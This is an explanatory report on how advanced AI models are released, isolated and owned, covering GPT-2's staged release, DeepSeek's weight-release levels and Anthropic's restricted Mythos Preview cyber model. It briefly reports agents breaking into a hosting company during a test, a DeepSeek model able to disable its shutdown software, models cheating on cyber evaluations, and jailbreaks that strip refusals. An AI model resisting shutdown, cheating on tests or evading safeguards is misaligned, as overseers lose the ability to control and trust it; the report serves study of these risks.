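# Preparing for advanced AI: when systems are released, how they are isolated, and who owns what they produce

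## The three decisions: release, connection and ownership

Three decisions largely determine who benefits from an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) system and who bears the risk. The developer decides when to release the system and to whom. Whoever runs the system decides which other computers and AI systems it may exchange data with. Investors, courts and lawmakers decide who owns the company behind it, who receives the profits, and who holds the rights to what the system writes or invents. Arguments about release go back at least to 2019, when OpenAI, the company that later built ChatGPT, delayed publishing its text generator GPT-2. By late 2026, the same arguments concern systems that can finish some programming jobs that take a skilled person a week.

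### Models, weights and agents

A model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from a very large set of numbers, called weights, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. To train a language model, engineers have it predict each next word in huge amounts of text and adjust the weights to make its predictions more accurate. Later training rewards helpful answers and correct solutions. The finished weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run and alter the model without the developer's help or consent. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability any developer has reached.

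Most people use a model through an online service and never handle its weights. The model runs on machines that the developer controls, so the developer can keep records, block some requests, change the model overnight or close an account. Businesses usually connect their own software to such a service through an API (application programming interface) and pay by the token, a small unit of text. By contrast, anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, where the developer cannot see what happens.

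An AI agent is a model with software that lets it use tools, for example to run code, edit files, browse the web or send messages. The software feeds the result of each step back into the model, which produces the next step, until the task ends. A chatbot's bad answer usually does harm only when a person acts on it, but an agent can do harm directly, so it matters a lot what the agent can access.

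### From internal use to published weights

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. Four are enough here, because hosted access (a web page) and API access raise nearly the same problems of control, as do downloadable and fully open release. Staged release is a way of moving between levels, in which the developer widens access in steps and checks for trouble before each one.

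| Position | Who uses the model | Who can monitor use | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | The developer's own staff | The developer; outsiders only with its permission | Yes, though work already done with the model remains |
| Limited access | Selected customers or testers, through a service | The developer | Yes, by withdrawing access |
| Public service | Anyone who signs up or pays | The developer, mostly with automated tools | Yes for future use, at a high cost in customers |
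| Published weights | Anyone with the hardware | Nobody as a whole; each operator sees its own copy | No |

According to *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), a developer that alone holds a model's weights can widen access gradually, filter inputs and outputs, and cut off customers who break the rules. The paper also points out that few of these controls still work once others have the weights, because small teams can then remove the safeguards cheaply. Safeguards on a service also fail when users find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions. But the operator of a service can block the jailbreak and ban the account, which nobody can do for copies on other people's computers.

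A developer that wants to limit access to a model therefore has to offer it as a service and keep the weights. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its Llama model to researchers on request, and Bernardi and colleagues recount that somebody leaked them online within a week. Meta had chosen who received the weights but had no way to stop those people from sharing them.

There is a case for publishing weights anyway, and some developers, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, do it as a policy. Bernardi and colleagues list the benefits as more innovation, less concentrated markets, wider distribution of decision-making power and better outside scrutiny. They weigh these against harms that open models have already caused, including fake sexual images of real people and child abuse material.

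Internal deployment is the release option that outsiders can see into least, although it looks like the safest because the system stays inside the company. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, had four researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for 11 weeks in 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that such access still depends on company policy. An internal model is easy to switch off, but any contribution it has already made to building its successor remains.

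The difference between a service and a file also limits what a government can order. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the US government should be able to block or reverse the release of a frontier model that presents unacceptable risks. The government could reverse the release of a service by ordering it switched off. If the weights had been published, an order might stop downloads from the official source and perhaps from the larger hosting sites, but existing copies would still work.

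### How abilities spread

A copy of a model's weights has all the abilities of the original, and whoever holds it can remove the restrictions that came with it. Developers can publish the weights deliberately, but weights can also be leaked or stolen without their agreement. Preventing this requires securing the file, and the security has to work every time because a single copy is enough to give someone else the whole model.

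Messages between agents carry information, such as a password, working code, a plan or a way to get past a filter, but no model weights. The receiving agent can use this information without new training because a language model's output depends on the text it is given. This makes messages the fastest channel, and agents can exchange them without human involvement, as in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face during a test. The effect can be temporary, since an agent that loses the text can no longer use the information, unless it has saved the message in a file that other agents can read. The defence is isolation, meaning technical limits on what a system can reach or exchange data with. Its strictest form is an air gap, the absence of any network link to the outside.

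Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another. Someone sends many questions to a strong model, then trains a weaker model on the answers until it tends to respond similarly. The weaker model gains some of the stronger model's ability, but rarely all of it. Ordinary customer access can be enough, so distillation works even against models whose weights never leave the developer. Providers can partly defend against it by limiting volume, looking for accounts that query in bulk, or hiding some of what the model produces. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 and reported in its system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, that it had strengthened its protections against unauthorized distillation (quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

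A rival can also train a comparable model from scratch without using any of the three channels, and this gets cheaper every year. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate of at least $4.6 million for the computing that trained OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020, and the company Mosaic's claim two years later that it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of that. So holding a model back mostly delays rivals, and the length of the delay depends on how far ahead the developer is.

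### What there is to own

A law firm might pay OpenAI for access to a model and use it to draft a contract. OpenAI's shareholders own the company. The firm's payment is revenue for OpenAI, and whatever remains after costs is profit. The draft is separate from both the company and its profit. If it counts as property at all, it belongs to the customer under the usual terms of such services.

Owning the company normally brings votes, which give some influence over when to release a model and how much to spend on safety. It also brings a claim on future profits, but a person or government can have control or profits without the other. A founder may keep control with a small share of the profits, and a government can tax the profits without any say in how the company runs. Outside investors can now own part of at least one frontier developer, Anthropic, which recently sold shares to the public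 for the first time, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Amodei's proposals for sharing the gains mostly concern profits and investment returns. He suggests that if AI permanently lowers the demand for human labour, taxes on the relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax could pay for a universal basic income. He also mentions universal capital accounts, which would hold investments in each person's name. Unlike a tax-funded income, an account that held AI shares would give people part ownership of the companies.

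Outputs (text, code, designs, inventions) raise a separate legal problem because copyright and patent law developed around human authors and inventors. They also matter commercially, since a developer whose model writes code for the next model keeps that code, which may be worth more than anything the developer sells to customers from the model.

### What the systems can do in late 2026

The most common measure is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, counted in the time a human expert needs, at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed with a given reliability. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour should finish about half of the tasks that take an expert an hour. The horizon doesn't measure how long the agent itself takes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a horizon of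 about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus.

METR published its newest measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relaying a report in The Information, puts the time horizon of recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a human work week, doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The growth rate is probably more certain than the horizon itself. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way.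 With an error that large, a horizon measured at 40 hours could be anywhere from about 17 to 92 hours.

The models do much worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America reports that METR asked them to design new AI evaluations and that METR's staff considered none of the results useful. The second-hand accounts differ slightly on the best models. Newsroom America reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, while Faisal says no model cleared it.

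Figures from inside the companies are also lower than the benchmark suggests. OpenAI's agents complete 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. The Russian technology site iXBT reports these numbers in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), with OpenAI's caveat that staff may have changed which tasks they hand over. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam requires 80% success and finds real task lengths of about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upward. This stricter threshold explains part of the difference between 16 minutes and a work week, since METR's headline figures are normally for 50% success. But when Naam uses 80% for both, the benchmark-based estimates are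 still 33 times OpenAI's real task length and 41 times Google's, which is reason to be cautious about taking "a week of work" literally.

Some unreleased models are more capable than the public ones. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that Anthropic has been using unreleased models in its own research, and that METR estimates the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI. Naam cites economists who think that increased spending and other inputs explain much of it. Outsiders can't determine which explanation is right because the key evidence is redacted.

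### How one decision limits the others

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up control over what the model is connected to, because each copy runs on a machine whose operator makes that decision. Suppose the model is unusually good at finding security flaws. If the developer later learns that agents running it are passing attack code to one another, it cannot isolate them.

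If the developer waits three months to test for this, it keeps the choice but gives up as much as $3 billion in sales, less whatever its older models still earn. The model also becomes more outdated during the wait. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of task that the best systems can handle grows by a factor of $2^{3/3.6}$, or about 1.8, in three months. Prices fall too. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that OpenAI set the API rates for GPT-6.2 Astra 20% below its predecessor's.

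How much shareholders lose from that delay depends on what else they own. Those who have invested in only one developer lose the sales, which may go to a competitor. A fund with stakes in every large developer would lose less, because some of those sales would go to other companies it has invested in. It would probably be more willing to wait, if it had any say in the release.

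## Publishing model weights: GPT-2 and DeepSeek

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but withheld the full model, which was unusual at a time when AI researchers mostly shared what they built. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on about 8 million web pages, and the largest version could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of mostly coherent text. The company worried that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam and phishing, so it first published a small version with 124 million parameters (roughly, the model's weights). It then released versions with 355 million parameters in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion on 5 November.

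Releasing GPT-2 in stages gave OpenAI time to look for misuse of the smaller models before publishing the larger ones, which a few university groups could study early.

### What OpenAI learned from GPT-2

OpenAI's *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage, Clark and colleagues, 2019) reports a study in which Cornell University researchers asked people to rate the credibility of text from different versions of GPT-2. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. The August release therefore added 0.65 points, while the November release, which OpenAI had delayed longest, added only 0.19. By this measure, the versions public by August already carried most of the risk from convincing fake text.

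Text from larger models was harder to detect. A simple detector classified 88% of texts correctly when the smallest model wrote the machine-generated ones, but 74% when the full model did. OpenAI then retrained another language model, RoBERTa, as a detector and reached about 95% on the full model's text. OpenAI didn't think this was accurate enough to use alone. If 100 of 10,000 posts are machine-written and the detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly, it flags 95 machine-written posts and 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so about five in six flagged posts come from people.

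OpenAI found people discussing GPT-2 as a tool for spam and phishing, but found no strong evidence that anyone had used it that way. That lack of evidence is only a weak sign of safety, because a developer has no record of what people do with a model on their own machines. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute retrained GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies, which showed that misuse was feasible.

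From the start, critics had called the danger exaggerated. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at the chipmaker Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading hype and fear while making its work harder to reproduce. Lipton (2019), in *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*, argued that GPT-2 was mainstream research, so withholding it would achieve little. He was mostly right about the effect of withholding it. In August, six months into OpenAI's nearly nine-month delay, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own similar 1.5-billion-parameter version, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

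The defence of OpenAI's decision is that it wanted to establish a practice before the stakes were high. In its February announcement, OpenAI called the decision an experiment, admitted that it might be wrong, and argued that the field would eventually need norms for publication. If that was the aim, the lack of visible harm doesn't count for much against the decision. The practice caught on only in part. Developers now commonly publish a risk assessment alongside a new model, but OpenAI stopped publishing the weights of its main models and sold access to GPT-3 as a service. The false alarm over GPT-2 probably also made later warnings easier to dismiss.

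### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, built its reputation on models that anyone could download. The South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* reported that the company was already testing for severe risks in 2025, but that Chinese companies did not announce such results. The Bulgarian article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* cites a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found that only 3.6% (about 31) of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies came with published safety tests.

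On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its rules for deciding which weights to release. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that the company rates each candidate separately in four risk areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model. In each area DeepSeek compares the candidate with the strongest open-weight models and with the frontier models that other developers offer only as a service. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* gives the conditions for each level.

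| Level | Ability in the risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight models | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight models, below the frontier | Red-line analysis, stricter safeguards and approval by an internal ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Committee approval, and a red-line analysis that ends with a documented safety margin |

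A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek treats as unacceptable. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) describes the safety margin as the distance between that line and the risk that remains after all protective measures. L3 is therefore a presumption against publishing, not a ban. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026), DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability if the remaining risk is too high.

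Rating each area separately catches a model that is mediocre overall but unusually good at, say, finding security flaws. DeepSeek also makes separate decisions about its online service and the weights, so it could offer a model on its website without ever letting anyone download it. The technology reporter 程 (2026) writes in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* that for L2 models, DeepSeek will consider a staged release and give priority to safeguards that still work after publication.

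A weakness of these levels is that both points of comparison move. Suppose DeepSeek has an L2 model that it considers too risky to publish. If a rival then publishes the weights of a stronger model, DeepSeek's drops to L1 without having changed. This is partly reasonable, because attackers can now use the rival's model anyway. But if several developers reason this way, each can justify a release slightly riskier than the others', and these small increases can add up to a large one. DeepSeek seems aware of the problem, since it records each release's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one, but the company decides how much weight to give the cumulative figure.

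### Why DeepSeek tests without its filters

People who download a model's weights don't get the software that filters requests and answers on the developer's online service. Suppose a model on its own complies with 40 of 100 requests for attack code, and the service's filter stops 38 of those answers. The same 100 requests would produce 2 failures through the website and 40 on a downloaded copy. A developer that relied on the website test would greatly underestimate how often the published model complies with such requests.

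DeepSeek therefore tests models without the service filters before it publishes them. Press accounts differ slightly on which models this covers. 程 lists the test as a condition for L2, while *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that it applies to every model DeepSeek intends to publish. TechNode's account is consistent with 刘's.

Even so, switching off the filters gives only a lower bound on what a determined user can get, because the model itself has learned to refuse some requests and anyone who holds the weights can train it to stop refusing. OpenAI addressed this in August 2025, when it published weights again with its gpt-oss models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues (2025) retrained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking and then measured the result, which is closer to what a well-resourced attacker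 would do.

The same issue affects another part of DeepSeek's assessment. The company asks what a model can do, then whether it tends to do it, and then whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. 刘 gives the example of a model that can deceive people but does not tend to. This distinction matters a lot for an online service but should matter much less for published weights, because the model already has the ability and a user can change its tendencies with further training.

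### What DeepSeek decides for itself

DeepSeek chooses the comparison models, sets the red lines and decides what margin is sufficient. It says its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement and an international discussion that is still at an early stage. The ethics committee that approves L2 and L3 releases has at least seven members from the company's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Several of them presumably have a direct interest in the release going ahead. The committee may invite outside experts when it sees a need.

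刘 doubts that voluntary promises of this kind will hold when they conflict with commercial interests, and 程 notes that nobody yet knows how to quantify the margin. Both objections seem right. Without a number, or at least a published test that a model must pass, outsiders can't tell whether a decision followed the policy.

They will get some information, though, because DeepSeek has promised to publish a model card (a description of the model and its tests) with each release, including a summary of the evaluations and the reasons for the decision. It also commissioned the Chinese safety group Concordia AI to evaluate its model V4-Pro-0813, and Concordia published the results on 25 November. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that a Chinese AI-safety group found stronger controls in DeepSeek's latest model than in earlier ones, but that the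 model could still disable software meant to shut it down. This is evidence about one of the four risk areas. How DeepSeek rates a successor with the same behaviour will be a useful test of the policy.

### Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot

Other Chinese developers had already started restricting their releases in the autumn. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba released the newest version of its flagship Qwen series without weights. It still publishes the weights of smaller models, including Qwen4-35B-A3B in early December. Withholding weights is the most effective of the measures because the dangerous file never leaves the company, but users of the full model lose all the benefits of open weights.

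Tencent and Moonshot AI chose to publish models that were weaker at hacking. According to The Straits Times' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*, Tencent filtered material on writing exploits, reverse engineering and penetration testing (authorised break-in attempts) out of the training data for its Hy4 model. Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the text and practice tasks it used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* reports that the model scored 81.0% on an internal test of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

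The failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%, but the filtered model still succeeded about four times out of five and beat its predecessor. Nobody outside Moonshot has verified these numbers. Even if they are accurate, filtering only slowed the growth of the model's hacking ability. Moonshot says it aims only to avoid publishing weights that would advance the frontier of cyber capability, so a model slightly below the best closed one would meet that aim.

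Filtering training data has one advantage over teaching a model to refuse, which is that it is harder to undo. A model that refuses still has the knowledge, so a little retraining brings it back, whereas a model that never saw the material has to learn it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on smaller models by filtering out text relevant to biological weapons. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of such text, far longer than models with other safeguards. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, which is a serious limitation when agents can search the web. Xiaojian Li, founder of the security company Fangcun AI, considers leaving out offensive material a good balance of cost and effect, according to Infobae's *Alibaba, Tencent y Moonshot AI quitaron a sus nuevos modelos de IA* (2026). That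 is probably a fair assessment for a developer that will publish its model anyway.

The Chinese government may be as responsible for these measures as the companies are. In October the Ministry of Commerce proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks, and models it deems "world-leading" could face limits on use abroad. A developer that expects such a rule has a good commercial reason to remove the abilities the rule would cover.

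### The case for open weights

Outsiders can study a published model in ways that a service doesn't permit. In October 2026, Interpretic AI measured how often Qwen3.8-27B censors answers to political questions in Chinese, then released a version with the censorship removed. Hirundo found that Qwen3-Coder wrote more or less secure code depending on which client the developer's instructions named. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) notes that both companies publish modified versions of Qwen and that no third party had replicated either finding by 1 November. A customer of a service could have made the same measurements, but modifying the models required the weights.

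Open weights also give users more control. A hospital can run a model on its own machines without sending patient records elsewhere, and no supplier can withdraw the model or suddenly change it. DeepSeek adds that defenders can adapt open models to their needs and depend less on any single provider. Moonshot similarly argues that more organisations could check the security of their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

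The effect on competition and power is harder to judge. Many companies can host the same open model, which tends to push prices down, and governments and developers are less able to cut off people they dislike. Supporters of open weights also suspect that safety rules protect incumbents. But Kimi K3.1 Pro has around 3 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up about 3 terabytes of memory, far more than any ordinary computer has, so most people will still depend on whoever owns the hardware. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) points out that widespread adoption of Chinese open models may create new kinds of dependence. It also notes that the Chinese government's support for these models may not last and that the business strategies behind them are unproven.

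### The case against

The main objection to publishing weights is that developers cannot undo a mistake. They can publish a safer version, but attackers have no reason to switch to it. Access to the weights, which let Interpretic AI remove censorship from Qwen, also lets others remove a model's refusals to help with hacking.

There is some evidence of actual harm. Ding and Anderson report that, according to researchers at the security company CrowdStrike, hackers used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. It isn't clear how much difference the open weights made, because hackers have also misused closed services and these hackers might have done the same. In attacks like these, publishing the weights adds only the harm that hackers couldn't have done with the next best tool.

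The two sides mainly disagree about how much a model adds to what attackers already have. If it adds little, supporters can favour publishing it even though the release can't be undone. Opponents can accept the benefits for research and still object to a model that is the first to make some attack easy. For most models to date, the supporters' argument looks stronger. It gets weaker as open models approach the frontier, because fewer comparable tools exist and defenders have had less time to prepare.

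### How far open models trail

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has estimated the lag between open and closed models in different ways. *How Far Behind Are Open Models?* (Cottier et al., 2024) compared benchmark scores and found gaps of 5 to 22 months, or about a year for the best open models. In October 2025, Epoch used an index that combines many benchmarks and estimated an average lag of around three months. Some of the apparent narrowing comes from the change of method. The three-month figure is also more than a year old, so it is a rough guide at best for December 2026. The practical lag may be longer if open developers train with benchmarks in mind or rely on distillation, since both can raise scores more than underlying ability.

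Even a short lag can mean a large difference in ability. If the best closed models have a time horizon of 40 hours, then with METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, an open model three months behind would have a time horizon of about 22 hours, and one a year behind would have about 4 hours.

The lag also limits what a closed developer can achieve by waiting. Suppose it could release a model in January, and open developers working independently will publish an equal one in May. Waiting until March protects the public from misuse of the closed model for two months, but the open model still arrives in May, so defenders get no extra time before everyone has the ability. If the closed developer waits until June, the open model comes first. But if the open developers learn from the closed model's outputs, a later release delays their model too, by up to the same amount.

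DeepSeek's policy could lengthen the lag, although probably not by much at first. A developer several months behind will rarely reach L3, so the strictest condition will seldom apply to it. If DeepSeek does catch up in some area but withholds the weights, the public will have to wait longer for an equivalent open model, until another developer publishes one.

In the January-to-May example, defenders have four months to find and fix the flaws that the new model could exploit. Without access to the model, they have to do this with weaker tools.

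## Limited access first: Claude Mythos Preview

A developer can help defenders by giving them a new model before anyone else. Anthropic did this on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, gave it to selected organisations that maintain important software, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, this was the first time Anthropic had published a model card without offering the model commercially.

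Anthropic withheld the model from public release because of its hacking ability. In a few weeks of testing, Mythos Preview found thousands of security flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Another flaw had been in the video software FFmpeg for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The model could also write working attacks on flaws. Attackers and defenders both begin by looking for flaws, so Anthropic wanted defenders to use the model first, while it built safeguards strong enough for a public release.

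### Who received the model

The access programme, Project Glasswing, began with 11 partners besides Anthropic: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations got access. They could use the model to scan their own code and open-source code (which anyone may read and reuse), and to run authorised break-in tests. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Once these ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security groups and promised a public report within 90 days.

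On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. Each new partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access.

### AISI's simulated attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had Mythos Preview attack a simulated company network. The simulation, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full control of the network, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the simulation, finishing in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it completed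 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6 came second with an average of 16.

In May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* With so few attempts, a difference at least this large would appear by chance in more than a third of such comparisons even if the two versions were equally good. The stronger evidence of improvement comes from Cooling Tower, a second simulation that the April version could not complete and the newer one completed in 3 of 10 attempts.

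Both simulations are easier than a real attack on a well-protected company. The model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending the network, and the model isn't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but says it can't tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

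The missing alarms affect how to read the success rate. An attacker who can retry freely and succeeds 30% of the time has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. On a monitored network, the first failure might alert staff, who could then lock the attacker out. AISI also reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which raises some doubt about what the scores measure.

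### What defenders found and repaired

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

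Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Outside security firms check many of the findings before Anthropic reports them to the maintainers, the people (often volunteers) who look after the code. By 22 May, the firms and Anthropic had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical in severity. They confirmed that 1,587 were real flaws and that 1,094 of those were high or critical. Maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws reported by then, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

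The number of reports then grew much faster than maintainers could handle. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded 1,596 reported flaws of all severities in 281 projects by 22 May. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) counted 5,087 reported flaws in 680 projects. Maintainers had patched 629 of these flaws, or 12%. Even that figure overstates how many users are safe, because it counts released fixes whether or not users have installed them.

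The security expert Bruce Schneier called the programme "a fantastic PR move". Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, objected that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic replies that publishing details of unpatched flaws would help attackers. It publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding so that outsiders can later check that Anthropic hasn't altered the record. They still have to wait to judge the quality of the finding.

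The security company VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, did a more detailed check in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). It calculated that developers had fixed 0.8% of 26,153 findings after nearly five months. This figure makes the programme look worse than it was, because nobody had checked most of the findings, and some will turn out to be duplicates or false alarms. The article's comparison of severity ratings is more damaging. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings.

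### How long a head start needs to be

Defenders gain from a head start only if they can repair flaws before attackers get an equivalent model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months in hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI describes this lag as preparation time for defenders, but warns that the estimate doesn't predict how soon open models will repeat Mythos Preview's large jump.

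Suppose a project receives reports of 60 serious flaws on the day defenders get access. The maintainers need two weeks to check the first reports and can then fix two flaws a week, and users take four weeks to install each fix. If $r$ is the number of fixes per week, $L$ the lead time in weeks and $d$ the six weeks for checking and installing, the number of flaws closed in time is

$$r(L-d).$$

With a lead of 17 weeks (about four months), the maintainers fix $2(17-6)=22$ flaws, and 38 remain open when attackers get the model. With 30 weeks (about seven months), they fix 48. If they could fix four flaws a week, they would fix 44 with the shorter lead. In this example, doubling the repair rate helps nearly as much as 13 extra weeks.

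In May, Anthropic reported that a high or critical flaw took two weeks to patch on average. That average can hide a long queue, especially if it covers only flaws that maintainers have already patched. Garrity quotes a dashboard total of 421 patches at around the end of August. The total rose to 629 by 2 November, or by about 21 patches a week. At that rate, maintainers would need about four years to clear the other 4,458 reports. This estimate is pessimistic, because some reports need no fix and the dashboard misses some patches. If only half of the reports needed fixing, it would still take about two years.

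Companies that repair their own code are much faster than volunteer projects. Anthropic says customers used Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. A head start therefore probably helps organisations with paid security staff most, while volunteer projects need more people to review and repair code at least as much as a stronger model.

An unpatched flaw is dangerous only if an attacker also finds it. Garrity counted 18 flaws that somebody had fixed before Anthropic reported them, which is some evidence that separate searches find the same flaws.

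Other models also matched parts of Mythos Preview's performance sooner than the lag suggests. By May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as Mythos Preview in April. TechInformed reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot has since published, completed the simulated attack in one of 10 attempts in July, less than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. However, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models. (CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.) Attackers may not need a model that fully matches those, though, if their targets are weakly defended.

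Limited access may lengthen the lead by making distillation harder. According to The Decoder, the US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models.

### The release and suspension of Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners with fewer safeguards. The most important safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for and block requests and answers that could help a hacker. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests as well, to leave a safety margin around the dangerous ones.

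A week before the 9 June release, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards good enough for such a release. That statement is hard to reconcile with the decision to go ahead. Anthropic responds that it doubled the number of staff working on safeguards in the month before launch, and that internal and external testers spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

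The US government intervened three days after the release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that an export control order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

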